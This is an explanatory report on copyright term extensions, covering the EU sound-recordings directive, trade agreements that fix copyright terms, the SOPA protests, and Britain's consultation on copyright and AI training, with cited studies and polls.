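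For new recordings, the gain depends on how quickly sales decline. If sales fall by 5% a year and the interest rate is 7%, extending the term from 50 to 95 years makes a new record worth 0.47% more to its owner. Liebowitz, in a study for the international record industry, assumed that sales drop to a quarter of their initial level after five years and then stay there forever. He estimated a gain of 5.6%, using a 5% interest rate. The Cambridge researchers thought 1% or less was reasonable.

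They then estimated what the country's overall gain or loss would be. Their formula is easier to follow as a series of yearly sums, which this report calculates from the values they chose.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| British record revenue in 2004 | £1,980 million |
| Part earned by recordings over 50 years old, if sales fall 6% a year | £90 million |
| Loss to people whom copyright prices deter from buying | £11 million |
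| Benefit of extra new recordings | £1 million |
| Net loss each year | £10 million |
| Present value of that loss continuing for ever, at 7% interest | £155 million |

The researchers reached the £11 million by assuming that would-be buyers lose 25p of enjoyment for each pound owners earn from old recordings, then halving the result because companies had made fewer records in the past. The £1 million is small because a company deciding what to record today would have to wait 50 years for the extra income. At 7% interest, it would value £90 million due then at about £3 million. The researchers assumed an elasticity of 0.7, so that £3 million would lead to about £2 million worth of extra recordings, and that the public gains 50p from each pound's worth.

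Discounting matters much more here than it did for future books, because the extension would also cover existing recordings and the loss would start at once.

Some of the inputs were little better than guesses. The researchers wrote that they were "truly in the dark" about how much value recordings under copyright bring to society. Their evidence on lost enjoyment came from a survey of students in Pennsylvania, a study of second-hand books and a study of medicines in India. But the figure they used for that loss, 25p, was at the bottom of a range that ran up to £2. With their other figures unchanged, a 1% rise in revenue would have to produce over 7% more recordings for the public to break even. The conclusion that the country would lose is therefore fairly robust, even though the £155 million is a rough figure.

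Performers would get little of the industry's gain. A standard contract gave the company the whole copyright, including any later extension, and paid the artist a royalty of perhaps 5% to 15% after deductions. At 10%, the performers' share of the £163 million would be about £16 million, and most of that would go to a few stars.

The trade argument was also much weaker than it had been for American songs. The United States and Australia, the most valuable markets for foreign recordings, already protected British recordings for as long as their own. The researchers thought that only India, Honduras and Guatemala might apply the rule of the shorter term, and that the British sales at stake there were worth less than $17 million a year. Britain bought about $1.5 billion of foreign recordings in 2004, and a longer British term would let the owners of foreign recordings charge for longer too.

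### The Commission and the pension argument

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had commissioned its own study in December 2005 from the Institute for Information Law at the University of Amsterdam. Commission staff had been sceptical of an extension in a 2004 working paper, reporting fears that a longer term would "diminish the choice of music on the market" and add no real incentive to make new recordings. The Amsterdam researchers rejected the main legal and economic arguments for an extension.

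In February 2008 Charlie McCreevy, the commissioner for the internal market, announced that he would propose a term of 95 years. He said that thousands of anonymous session musicians who had played on records in the late 1950s and 1960s would soon lose their airplay royalties, and that "these royalties are often their sole pension". The European Commission's *Impact assessment on the legal and economic situation of performers* (2008) built on the same concern. Many musicians start their careers in their early twenties, so a guitarist who played on a hit at 22 would lose protection at 72, whereas composers cannot outlive their copyright. The record industry added that income from old records would pay for new talent, and that Europe needed to compete with America on equal terms. Monseau (2009) writes that the French government particularly encouraged the proposal.

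Some 50 academics and others replied in *Creativity stifled?* (2008), a statement drafted by the Bournemouth law professor Martin Kretschmer. On the pension argument, they allowed that there was perhaps a moral case for paying musicians during their lifetimes. But they estimated from the accounts of several collecting societies, which gather royalties for musicians, that the typical performer received a few hundred pounds a year. "£250 a year is not a pension," they wrote. If broadcasters went on paying the same total in licence fees, the societies would divide it among more recordings. They also reported that in Sweden, where the copyright term for composers had grown by 20 years in the 1990s, the share of performance royalties that went to dead composers rose from 2.4% in 1995 to 14.1% in 2006.

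The Commission published its proposal in July. Bernt Hugenholtz, who directed Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, complained to the Commission's president in the institute's *Open Letter concerning European Commission's 'Intellectual Property Package'* (2008). The memorandum explaining the proposal cited studies supplied by interested parties but did not mention the Amsterdam study, and stated that "there was no need for external expertise". The impact assessment mentioned the study once, in a footnote. Hugenholtz wrote that he had never expected the Commission to adopt the institute's recommendations in full. He wanted it to tell the Parliament and the member states what its advisers had found, and to answer them where it disagreed. He was defending his own institute's work, but this was a modest request, given that officials had discussed the study with its authors at every stage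 and approved it.

The industry's evidence was harder for outsiders to check than the independent studies, which anyone could read. According to *Creativity stifled?*, the Commission relied heavily on the PwC study, which was not open to public scrutiny. The BPI had consultants write a critique of the Cambridge study and refused to publish it. The Cambridge researchers got a copy from somebody else, and the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law objected in its reply that policy-makers appeared to have received the critique in confidence.

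### From 95 years to 70

The British government had accepted Gowers's advice. In July 2007 it rejected a campaign for a 70-year term, repeating his findings that most performers would not benefit and that the trade balance would suffer (Filewrapper's *UK rejects proposal for 20 year copyright extension for sound recordings* (2007)). But in December 2008 the culture secretary, Andy Burnham, said there was a moral case for performers to benefit from their work throughout their lives. In *Open Letter re. Proposed Copyright Term Extension for Sound Recordings*, the economist Rufus Pollock and others protested at the "sudden, and unexplained" reversal and pointed out that Gowers had considered and rejected both 70 and 95 years. The government had not commissioned any new study that overturned his.

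An EU law of this kind needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote. At a meeting in the Parliament in January 2009, the Finnish sound archivist Pekka Gronow objected that nobody had studied the effect on broadcasters, who made more recordings than the record labels (Intellectual Property Watch's *EU copyright term extension meets vocal opposition in Parliament* (2009)). Later that year the Parliament voted for a term of 70 years instead of 95.

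The Parliament's cut from 45 extra years to 20 was a real compromise for recordings released decades later, but it cost the industry almost nothing on existing recordings. By PwC's figures, 20 extra years were worth £156 million and 45 extra years £163 million, so the companies kept about 96% of the value they had asked for. The years that the Parliament removed were so distant that they had little present value.

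The proposal then stalled in the Council, where opponents had enough votes to block it. Iptegrity infers from the lists of opponents that Britain and Denmark changed sides (*EU Council deadlock on music copyright released*). On 12 September 2011 the Council adopted the directive without debate. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden voted against, and Austria and Estonia abstained (Agence Europe's *Protection of artists' rights extended to 70 years* (2011)). Sweden declared that the extension was "neither fair nor balanced" (Intellectual Property Watch).

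Bournemouth University's *Comment on copyright term extension* (2011) says that ageing artists led the praise for the extension, while the multinational record companies had paid for the campaign. That is fair about the money, but performers were more than a front for the companies. According to Agence Europe, their own organisations joined the producers in welcoming the result.

The directive included measures for performers that apply only during the added 20 years. Record companies must pay 20% of certain revenues into a fund for session musicians who were originally paid a single fee. Companies may no longer deduct old advances and costs from artists' royalties, a rule known as the clean slate. A performer can also end the contract if the company fails to offer the recording in sufficient quantity.

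### What the extension paid

The directive did not revive expired rights, and Britain applied it from November 2013. The Beatles' first single, "Love Me Do", came out in October 1962 and entered the public domain as a recording in January 2013. Their recordings released in 1963 are protected until the end of 2033.

The British Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright term extension for sound recordings* (2018) added up the payments. From 2014 to 2016, record companies earned at least £3.7 million from their exclusive rights in recordings that would otherwise have been out of copyright. They paid a fifth of that into the session fund. Recordings in the extended term also earned £3.4 million from broadcasting and public performance, which companies and performers shared about equally. In all, performers received about £2.3 million, and the companies at least £4.7 million before paying royalties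 to their featured artists.

After administration costs, the session fund for 2016 had about £365,000 for more than 3,500 musicians, an average of just over £100 each. Payments into the fund rose from £79,000 for 2014 to £428,000 for 2016, and it will not cover a full 20 years of recordings until 2033. It may yet matter to people who played on the hits of the 1970s, but it came late for the session players of the early 1960s, whom McCreevy had described, and paid them very little.

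The prediction that the same money would be split more ways also seems to have come true. The society that collects British airplay royalties told the government that the £3.4 million came mainly from sharing existing revenue among more recordings, and only partly from extra licence fees. So most of what older performers gained from airplay would otherwise have gone to other performers and record companies.

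Researchers who examined the directive for the European Parliament reached a similar verdict. In *The seven-year itch*, published by Wolters Kluwer, they called the improvement in performers' welfare "modest at best". They also found no legal basis for the Commission's claim that Europe's shorter term disadvantaged its performers abroad.

The European Commission had to report on Directive 2011/77/EU by November 2016 but did not do so until July 2025. Its *Report on the application of Directive 2011/77/EU* (2025) concludes that the directive met its objectives but concedes that its economic effect is difficult to isolate. Collecting societies and performers' associations told the Commission's researchers that the session fund had so far done little for performers' incomes. Very few performers had used the right to end a contract, because putting a recording on a streaming service counts as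 offering it in sufficient quantity. The Commission expects larger payments as popular records of the 1970s and 1980s reach their fiftieth year. That forecast is plausible, but the report cites little quantitative evidence that the directive had met its objectives by 2025.

### What happened to the old records

In *It Was 50 Years Ago Today* (2022), Watson, MacGarvie and McKeon compared recordings by the same artist before and after copyright expired, using songs by artists who were popular in Britain in the 1960s. Re-releases on CD and vinyl rose by roughly 160% to 340%, mostly because of labels that specialise in reissues. Expiry made no difference to availability on Spotify, which licenses whole catalogues at once and so already had nearly every song by most of these artists.

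In concerts, by contrast, the original artists performed a song between 57% and 85% less often once the recording's copyright had expired. The researchers' explanation is that concerts advertise records, and artists prefer to advertise records that still earn them money. This somewhat supports Liebowitz's view that owners promote old works because they profit from them, although artists who drop one song presumably perform another in its place.

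Classical recordings on disc show a similar pattern. Cuntz, Muscarnera and Oguguo (2024), in *Are the best tunes played on the oldest fiddles?*, used a library catalogue of European recordings from 1902 to 2018. When rights in a recording expired, physical re-releases rose by 11% to 58%, depending on the statistical model. Digital releases also rose, unlike in the Spotify study, perhaps because companies had put less of the classical catalogue online.

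So the 2011 directive probably kept many reissues off the shelves, as its critics had warned. But it seems to have had little effect on the choice of 1960s pop for people who stream music. The academics could not have known that in 2008, when Spotify was just starting.

### Fairness to performers

A minister could accept every figure in the Cambridge study and still vote for the directive because they believe a 75-year-old singer should be paid when a radio station plays her record. Economists cannot refute this belief, because it is a value judgement about how much an old musician's income should matter. A government can properly overrule its advisers for this reason.

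But the experts had considered fairness, and they explained why this law was a poor way to achieve it. The Cambridge study gave Gowers two options if he wanted performers to be paid for longer. He could recommend a right to payment that they could not sign away, or extend performers' rights and leave the companies' copyright alone. The study found a precedent in the British act of 1911, which lengthened copyright but kept the added years from passing to publishers under old contracts. When Britain revived expired copyrights after the 1993 directive, it let anyone use the revived works in return for a reasonable royalty, and the same rule could have provided income for old performers without giving anybody a monopoly. *Creativity stifled?* likewise proposed payments for living performers only, along with social security and better contracts.

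The directive instead gave record companies the exclusive right and most of the money, paid estates as well as living musicians, and rewarded stars far more than session players. Anyone who put fairness to ageing performers first had good reason to prefer one of the alternatives. The commissioned studies could not settle whether that fairness should come first, but they did show that the directive served it badly. This was the point the Commission most needed to answer, and it could have done so without accepting any estimate of public welfare.

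The directive also has a more practical defence. *Creativity stifled?* recalls that British publishers opposed a longer copyright before 1842 while the extra term was to go to authors, and that many changed their minds once that clause was removed. It concludes that extensions do not pass without support from the businesses that exploit the works. A politician who wanted to help session musicians in 2011 might have decided that a fifth of the revenue was the most they could get, because the companies would not campaign for a law that gave performers everything. That may well have been true, but it is a judgement about the companies' political strength, and neither Gowers nor the Amsterdam institute had been asked to advise on that.

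## Copyright length in trade treaties, and why US extensions stopped

Britain could not repeal the 2011 directive while it belonged to the European Union, and when it left, it signed a trade agreement with the Union that committed it to the same copyright terms. Many other governments can also lengthen copyright by an ordinary vote but would have to break an agreement with other countries to shorten it.

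### Why copyright is hard to shorten

The Berne Convention sets a minimum copyright term of life plus 50 years but no maximum. The minimum is almost impossible to lower, because the treaty has more than 180 members and they can revise it only by a unanimous vote. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, adopted the same minimum in 1994, also without a maximum, and added stronger enforcement. A government that breaks TRIPS can face a complaint like the one Europe brought over music in American restaurants, and trade sanctions if it loses and does not comply.

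A country with a term of life plus 70 years could therefore drop the last 20 without breaking either treaty, unless it had also promised them in a trade agreement, as many countries have.

Owners might also demand compensation. The American constitution forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, and Australia's has a similar rule. Courts might not treat a shorter copyright as a taking, but a cautious legislature would probably avoid the question by shortening copyright only for future works. If Congress returned to life plus 50 for works created from 2027 onwards, for example, readers would gain nothing until 2078, when works created in 2027 by authors who died that year would enter the public domain.

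A country that shortens its copyright term alone also gives up income abroad, because under the rule of the shorter term, European countries would stop protecting its authors' works 20 years earlier. That could be expensive for the United States, which exports a great deal of music and film. A country that imports most of its culture would probably gain more from cheaper access at home than its authors would lose in Europe.

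Australia is such a country, and its government's economic advisers preferred a much shorter term. In a 2016 draft, quoted by Conventus Law (2016), the Productivity Commission suggested 15 to 25 years from a work's creation, but conceded that Australia had "no unilateral capacity to alter copyright terms". The Productivity Commission's *Reforming Australia's intellectual property arrangements* (2017) gives the example of a 35-year-old who creates a work in 2016 and lives to 85, leaving it in copyright until 2136, although most works stop earning money within a couple of years. The commission still recommended no change, because Australia would first have had to renegotiate Berne, TRIPS and its trade agreement with the United States. It proposed a broad fair-use exception instead.

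### Australia's biggest concession

In 2000 an expert committee advised the Australian government not to extend copyright without a thorough and independent review of the costs and benefits, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3*, part of a Senate committee's 2004 report on the trade agreement with the United States. The government accepted the advice in 2001. During the trade talks the minister, Mark Vaile, said that many Australians opposed an extension and that "we are arguing that case". But in 2004 the government agreed to add 20 years to the copyright term without the review. Its officials called this the biggest single concession Australia had made. The longer term took effect on 1 January 2005.

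Three studies were in circulation by then.

| Study | Who commissioned it | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Consulting Group, 2003 | The Motion Picture Association | Costs and benefits would roughly cancel out |
| Centre for International Economics, 2004 | The Australian government | The extension was unlikely to encourage new works and might cost consumers something; no figure |
| Philippa Dee, 2004 | The Senate committee | A cost of up to A$88 million a year eventually, or up to A$700 million in present value |

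Even the film industry's study estimated a loss of A$43 million in the twentieth year, according to *Free Trade Agreement could stop Australians from using "Happy Birthday"*, a film-maker's submission to the parliament. The study's consultants expected that having the same term as Australia's trading partners would save enough to offset this loss, though they admitted that the whole debate lacked reliable numbers.

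Dee, an economist, reached her figure of A$88 million by assuming that Australia's net royalty payments to foreigners would rise by 25%. That is about the rise to expect if works earned as much in their last years as in their first, since 20 years is a quarter of 80. The trade department objected that most works lose their value quickly, and said that allowing for this would make the figure "relatively insignificant". An agency that collects royalties for authors supported the department with its own research, which found that works by authors dead for 50 to 70 years made up only 0.02% of the copying in schools and universities. Dee's figure is therefore best read as a ceiling. But the department's objection only makes the cost smaller, and the government's own consultants had not found that Australia would gain from the extension.

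A reasonable minister might still have accepted the clause in return for other trade benefits. Peter Gallagher, a trade consultant, told the senators that the agreement as a whole would probably make Australia richer. But he objected that the government had weighed the length of copyright against unrelated trade benefits, when it should have weighed the interests of Australia's own creators and consumers. Members of parliament who wanted those benefits had to accept the copyright clause too.

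Opponents had little chance to influence the text. A libraries' group complained that it had taken part in consultations without learning which clauses the negotiators were discussing, and saw them only when the government released the draft in March 2004. The trade department replied that it had consulted very broadly. Both may be right, since officials can hold many meetings without showing anybody the draft. The negotiators had already finished the text by the time two parliamentary committees reported on the agreement. The Senate committee described the evidence it received as overwhelmingly against the extension. *The Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement*, a report by another committee of the Parliament of Australia, recorded a considerable number of submissions on both sides.

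### The American trade advisers

American copyright owners had a formal way to advise their government's negotiators. Under the Trade Act of 1974, officials appoint committees, mostly drawn from industry, to advise on trade talks. The intellectual property committee, then called IFAC-3, reported that the copyright text achieved everything American industry had sought, apart from a few shortcomings. Australia had agreed to 70 years for sound recordings and films instead of the 95 the industry wanted, and the committee urged negotiators to get 95 from other countries.

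Australia is a small market, and the US International Trade Commission expected the copyright and patent clauses to have only a limited effect on American industry. But the committee, IFAC-3, predicted in *The U.S.-Australia Free Trade Agreement (FTA)* (2004) that other countries would be much easier to persuade to accept high levels of protection now that both a rich country and several poor ones had done so. Burrell and Weatherall (2008), in *Exporting Controversy?*, judged the copyright gains from the agreement "limited, at best". Weatherall had opposed the copyright chapter before the Senate committee.

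IFAC-3 also stated that it had not seen a draft of the chapter until the talks ended, but it had more influence than this suggests. The chapter followed a model text that American officials had refined over six trade agreements, and the committee stressed that it had worked closely with them to develop that model. Much of what its members wanted was already in the model when the Australian talks began.

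The system is still in place, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Intellectual Property Rights* (2026) renews the committee, now called ITAC 14, until 2030. It is one of 15 industry committees, each with up to 50 members who have experience of the industry or subject, according to a 2026 notice in the Federal Register. The charter of the committee for chemicals and medicines, also from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026), explains that members present "the views and interests" of an American company or organisation. They are therefore not "special government employees", temporary officials who must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules. The government expects these advisers to be partial, which is sensible if it also hears from the people who would pay.

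The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) negotiates American trade agreements with advice from committees. *USTR's Advisory Committee on Intellectual Property Rights* (Scherer, 2004) reported that public-interest groups were still asking for a voice on the intellectual-property committee. In March 2004, the USTR (2004) published reports on the trade agreement with Australia from 32 advisory committees with more than 750 members in total. Only the labour unions' committee urged Congress to reject the agreement.

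Outsiders can read the committees' charters and final reports, but they usually cannot see the advice while it might still change the text. The law lets officials close a meeting and withhold its papers if disclosure would seriously weaken the American bargaining position. This secrecy makes sense for tariffs, where a country does not want to reveal the least it would accept. It is harder to justify for copyright, because the clauses a country proposes also bind that country.

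### Canada and New Zealand

The United States next sought the longer term through the Trans-Pacific Partnership, an agreement among 12 countries. Techdirt's *Recording Industry Whines That It's Too Costly To Keep Copyright Terms* (2016) complained that the agreement would require every member to have a term of at least life plus 70. Six members still had life plus 50, according to the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia. The Trump administration withdrew in January 2017 for reasons unrelated to copyright, and the remaining 11 countries suspended the requirement.

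Canada avoided the extra 20 years only until 2018, when it accepted them in a new trade agreement with the United States and Mexico. The agreement gave it until the end of 2022 to comply. In 2019 a committee of its House of Commons recommended that owners should have to register their works before they could enforce copyright during the added years, which would have let forgotten works become free to use on the old schedule. Parliament extended the term without this condition, effective 30 December 2022. Works by authors who died in 1972 would have entered the public domain two days later, but will now stay in copyright until the end of 2042.

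New Zealand's government estimated in 2016 that the same extension would cost the country an average of about NZ$55 million a year over the very long term. New Zealand avoided that cost for a while when the Pacific clause was suspended, but it then promised the longer term in agreements with Britain and the European Union. *Updates to the Copyright Act*, from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, gives deadlines of 1 May 2028 for the European agreement and 31 May 2028 for the British one. The government announced on 26 May 2026 that it was moving ahead with the extension.

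Recorded Music NZ, which had lobbied for the change for two decades, welcomed the end of an "unfair anomaly". The minister, Cameron Brewer, said in the New Zealand National Party's *Creative and cultural sector gets further copyright support* (2026) that the extension would keep well-known works earning for the artists who created them. This is partly true for recordings, since a singer may well be alive 50 years after a record's release, but the added years for books and songs begin 50 years after the author's death. Brewer also announced changes to help libraries, museums and archives, much as Congress had made allowances for libraries in 1998.

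### The bills that failed in 2012

In the United States, copyright owners lost an important fight in January 2012. They had asked Congress for a way to stop Americans from reaching foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. The House bill was the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), and the Senate bill was the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA). The bills would have let the Attorney General obtain court orders telling internet providers to block such a site, search engines to remove links to it, and advertising and payment companies to stop dealing with it.

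The House Judiciary Committee heard six witnesses in November 2011, and only the one from Google opposed the bill outright. Similarly, Peter Jaszi had been the only opposing witness when the Senate considered the copyright term in 1995. This time opponents also appealed to the public. On 18 January 2012, after a discussion among about 1,800 of its volunteers, Wikipedia closed its English-language site for a day and showed visitors how to contact their representatives. Google covered its logo with a black bar and collected some seven million signatures. Several sponsors withdrew their support. Two days after the protest, the lawmakers in charge of the bills in both chambers postponed them, and neither bill reached a floor vote.

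There is a good case for calling the bills' defeat one industry's victory over another. Search engines and social networks would have had to obey court orders issued under the bills, and they had lobbyists and lawyers to argue their case. Because their interest was concentrated, they would not count as unorganised under Olson's theory. They also controlled the pages on which millions of people read about the bills.

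But if only the two industries had mattered, Congress would probably have exempted search engines and passed the rest, a settlement like the one the industries had reached in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The bills collapsed instead, which suggests that the calls and signatures had considerable influence. The websites had also reduced the effort that Olson weighed against the benefit of taking part. A citizen who would not give up an afternoon for a bill may spend two minutes on one if somebody else provides the explanation and the telephone number. In 2012 members of the public made the calls and gave the signatures, while technology firms and Wikipedia did much of the organising. The victory was the public's too, though it came largely on a question where the public had rich allies.

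The later extensions in Canada and New Zealand fit this reading. Readers there had internet access and campaign groups, but the large technology firms had little to lose from longer copyright in old novels. The extensions were also part of trade agreements that many people wanted for other reasons.

### Why Congress added no more years

For much of the twentieth century, American politicians treated longer copyright as routine. Jaszi recalls in *What Didn't Happen* that in 1962 Congress passed the first of nine stopgap laws that kept old copyrights from expiring until the 1976 Act was ready. The Justice Department had called the first one unwise because the public had an interest in works entering the public domain early. Hale Boggs, a House leader, replied that a Beethoven concert cost as much as one of contemporary music. In 1995 Jaszi warned senators that another 20 years would be a down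 payment on "perpetual copyright on the installment plan".

Congress would have had to pass another extension by the end of 2018 to keep works from 1923 from entering the public domain, but nobody introduced a bill. In January 2018 a reporter for Ars Technica asked the main copyright owners' groups about their plans, and Techdirt's *Copyright Maximalists Throw In The Towel On Term Extension* quotes their answers. The record companies' association said that an extension was "not something we are pursuing". The film studios' association said only that it knew of no proposals. The Authors Guild opposed an extension because many of its members used public-domain works, and would probably have supported a return to a term of the author's life plus 50 years "if it were politically feasible".

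Jaszi mainly credits the internet for the end of US extensions. Once ordinary people could find old texts and pictures online and rework them, he argues, they began to see the public domain as a source of material rather than a place for neglected works. He also credits the *Eldred* case and the campaigns that followed. Techdirt thinks the copyright owners' groups knew they would lose because opponents could now mobilise online.

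Rosen puts more weight on what copyright owners wanted. They cared most about piracy and the limits on platforms' liability, and later about companies that train AI on their work. When the Copyright Office asked for comments on the liability rules at the end of 2015, it received more than 92,000. Rosen also notes that by 2024 Google's parent company had a stock market value of over $2 trillion, about ten times that of Disney. This gap helps explain why owners worried about platforms, but it is weak evidence that technology companies' money prevented an extension. Technology companies were also active in Washington in 1998, and they bargained over liability for what their users uploaded, not over the length of copyright.

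A simpler reason for the silence is that copyright owners had lost their best argument for a longer term. In the 1990s they could point to 20 years of European royalties that Americans would miss. By 2018 the American term for authors matched Europe's, so another extension would have brought in little from Europe unless Europe extended its own term first. Supporters would have had to ask for more money from American readers while organised opponents watched. Fear of another SOPA is not enough to explain the silence either, since a *Washington Post* article still called a new lobbying push "almost inevitable" in October 2013, almost two years after the protests.

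In 2018, record companies did seek federal rights in recordings from before 1972, including royalties from digital radio. These recordings had only state protection, which in many cases would have lasted until 2067, and the companies wanted the federal rights to last as long. Lawrence Lessig and several public-interest groups objected, and Senator Ron Wyden took up their case. The Music Modernization Act gave the companies their royalties but put the oldest recordings into the public domain earlier, starting in 2022 with those from before 1923. Organised critics were thus able to improve a bill that the industry badly wanted. To prevent another extension of the general term, they may only have had to make a request that was already unlikely to succeed look harder to win.

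Congress could not return to life plus 50, the term the Authors Guild prefers, without breaking the trade agreement with Australia. The clause that American negotiators wrote into that agreement applies to both countries, so the trade advisers of 2004 helped to fix the American term as well as the Australian one.

### A British proposal in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, a former director of strategy to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, proposed that some British works should earn royalties forever to fund the arts. Charalambous and Thomas (2026), in *Will the UK tinker with CDPA 1998*, describe a voluntary scheme in which a collecting organisation would pay the royalties into a cultural endowment fund. They trace the idea to the play *Peter Pan*, whose rights J. M. Barrie gave to a London children's hospital. After the copyright expired at the end of 1987, Parliament granted the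 hospital's charity a permanent royalty.

Njoku-Goodwin began with composers whose royalties already go to charity, such as Ralph Vaughan Williams and Benjamin Britten. Vaughan Williams died in 1958, so his music will leave copyright at the end of 2028. The literary blog The Common Reader points out that Njoku-Goodwin sits on the board of Britten Pears Arts, which receives just under £2 million a year from Britten's estate. The proposal could also cover the works of C. S. Lewis, Ian Fleming, Noël Coward, J. R. R. Tolkien and Agatha Christie, which are due to leave copyright between 2034 and 2047.

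Richard Morrison, a critic at *The Times*, endorsed the plan as a way to use copyright for the public good at no cost to taxpayers. The blog The Common Reader replied that readers, audiences and film-makers would pay instead. It argued that estates would have good reason to join, since they were about to lose the income anyway, and that charities would lobby to be included. It preferred to encourage donations through the tax system.

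Charalambous and Thomas, who work at a law firm, saw no sign that the government was behind the idea and doubted that it would become a priority. They expected opposition from broadcasters, production companies and writers who wanted to adapt the works, and thought the scheme would conflict with the Berne Convention. Since Berne sets only a minimum term, that objection would probably have to rest on its rules about equal treatment for foreign authors. A permanent royalty would be less restrictive than a longer copyright, because anyone who paid could use the work without permission. The Common Reader found it unclear whether Njoku-Goodwin wanted only a royalty or a full copyright, which would include the right to refuse permission.

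## Britain's open consultation on copyright and AI training

In December 2024 the British government invited comments from anyone on whether companies should be allowed to train AI models on copyrighted works without a licence. The dispute concerned almost everybody who had put a photograph, a song or an article on the internet, whereas Njoku-Goodwin's scheme would mainly concern a few famous estates.

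To train a model, a developer copies billions of texts, pictures or recordings, often from public web pages, and converts them into a form that a computer can process. With text, the model then repeatedly guesses missing words, and software adjusts the numbers inside the model according to how good the guesses were. Any one work has little influence on those numbers. The finished model does not store works as a library does, although it may reproduce one that appeared many times in the training data.

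Technology firms compare training to reading. Vinous Ali, who represented start-ups at a hearing in the UK Parliament, described it as "permission to learn on a machine-level scale". Copyright has never stopped anyone from learning facts or ideas from a book. Creators answer that training involves copying works, which the law reserves to the copyright owner, and that the resulting model then competes with them for work.

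British law on AI training favours creators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) concludes that a company probably cannot legally copy copyrighted works for training without a licence from each owner. The exception for data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material, covers only non-commercial research. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, and courts have yet to decide most of the 70 or more cases about it. The European Union allows commercial data mining unless the owner has objected.

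But British copyright law covers only copying done in Britain, so a company can copy British novels in California and sell the finished model in London. In November 2025 the High Court ruled on such a case, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. The judge held that importing a model could infringe copyright, but only if the model contained copies of the works, and Getty had not shown that it did. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Getty had dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial, so the judgment left much of the law unsettled.

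### The four options

The government said it wanted owners to control their works, developers to have easy access to them, and everyone to know more about what went into a model. It offered four options. The shares below come from the UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement published that December, and cover the 10,112 responses to the government's online survey. A further 1.5% of those responses named no option.

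| Option | What it would do | Share of online responses |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Keep the present law, under which commercial training in Britain usually needs a licence | 7% |
| Licences in all cases | Strengthen copyright, with duties to disclose training data and possible rules for models trained abroad | 88% |
| Broad exception | Let developers train on anything they can lawfully access | 0.5% |
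| Exception with an opt-out | Let developers train on anything they can lawfully access unless the owner has objected, with duties to disclose training data | 3% |

The government told respondents that it preferred the exception with an opt-out, which resembled European law. Copyright owners would have had to object in a form that computers could read. A newspaper can do this by adding a file to its website with instructions for web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay off it, but a photographer can't add that file to the hundreds of other people's websites where their pictures appear. Co-authors might also disagree about opting out, and a developer might already have copied a work before its owner objected.

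Creators and developers both objected to this option. Creators predicted that hardly any of them would manage to opt out, so developers would get nearly everything for free. Several developers of the largest models predicted that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be almost useless. Nobody had good evidence on how many owners would opt out.

### Who answered

The consultation ran for ten weeks, until 25 February 2025. The government promised that people, not AI, would read every response, and assigned about eighty officials to the task. Most responses came from creators and the creative industries, including many individuals. More than 3,000 responses followed template letters or survey answers that campaigners had circulated.

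The templates do not explain the lopsided result. Even if all 3,000 had come through the online survey and asked for licences in all cases, about 83% of the remaining responses would still have done so. Including emails made more difference. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) added the preferences that people had expressed by email, for a total of 11,520 responses. Support for licences in all cases fell to 81%, and support for no change rose to 10%. This implies that, very roughly, only a third of the emails had asked for licences in all cases.

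The two most popular options were also more similar than they appear. Many respondents who chose licences in all cases were content with existing copyright law and wanted help enforcing it, above all by making developers disclose what they had used. More than nine in ten respondents therefore opposed any new exception for commercial training.

Some people took the consultation results for the opinion of the country. The headline of TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* claimed that just 3% "of the public" agreed with the government, and *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) said the result looked like "a public mandate". The Writers' Guild of Great Britain said, more accurately, that creators and the creative industries had spoken in high numbers, according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted Works*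 (2025).

The respondents chose themselves, and people with a lot at stake are much more likely to answer. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 5,000 are creators. Nine in ten creators want licences in all cases, but only four in ten other residents do, so overall support is 42.5%. If one in ten creators and one in a thousand other residents answer a consultation, it receives 595 responses, and 82% of them favour licences in all cases. Doubling the responses from both groups would produce the same misleading 82%.

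Counting responses also gives every respondent equal weight. TechUK, which represents firms across the British technology sector, and the Society of Authors each sent one response, which counted as much as one from a person who had signed a template.

A poll that questions only one side will get one-sided answers. *UK AI Ecosystem Poll Shows The Importance Of Copyright And AI Regulation* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, reports that 99% of 500 developers, investors and others in British AI thought the field relied on mining public data. In one survey of musicians, 99% said that developers had scraped their work without consent. When a collecting society for artists asked its members a similar question, however, only 22% said they had identified such use, and 63% were unsure.

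### What the wider public thinks

Pollsters try to avoid this problem by choosing whom to ask, but the sponsor still chooses the question. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* describes a YouGov survey of 2,221 adults that Cambridge paid for, in which 67% thought technology companies should pay for the content they used and 9% thought they should not. CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) describes a poll that the trade association commissioned, in which supporters of letting models learn from public online content outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points overall and by 37 points among people who used AI.

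The two results are compatible, because a person can believe both that a company may train on public web pages and that it should pay. The publisher asked about payment, while the trade association asked about learning from websites, blogs and forums, which sounds harmless. A margin of 14 points also doesn't show how many people had no opinion.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) came closer to the consultation's question, asking whether companies should be able to train on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent. Among participants from the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, while among AI practitioners 64% were against and 31% in favour. The paper compares two groups and wasn't designed to measure British opinion, but the practitioners' opposition is striking because many of them would gain from easier access to data.

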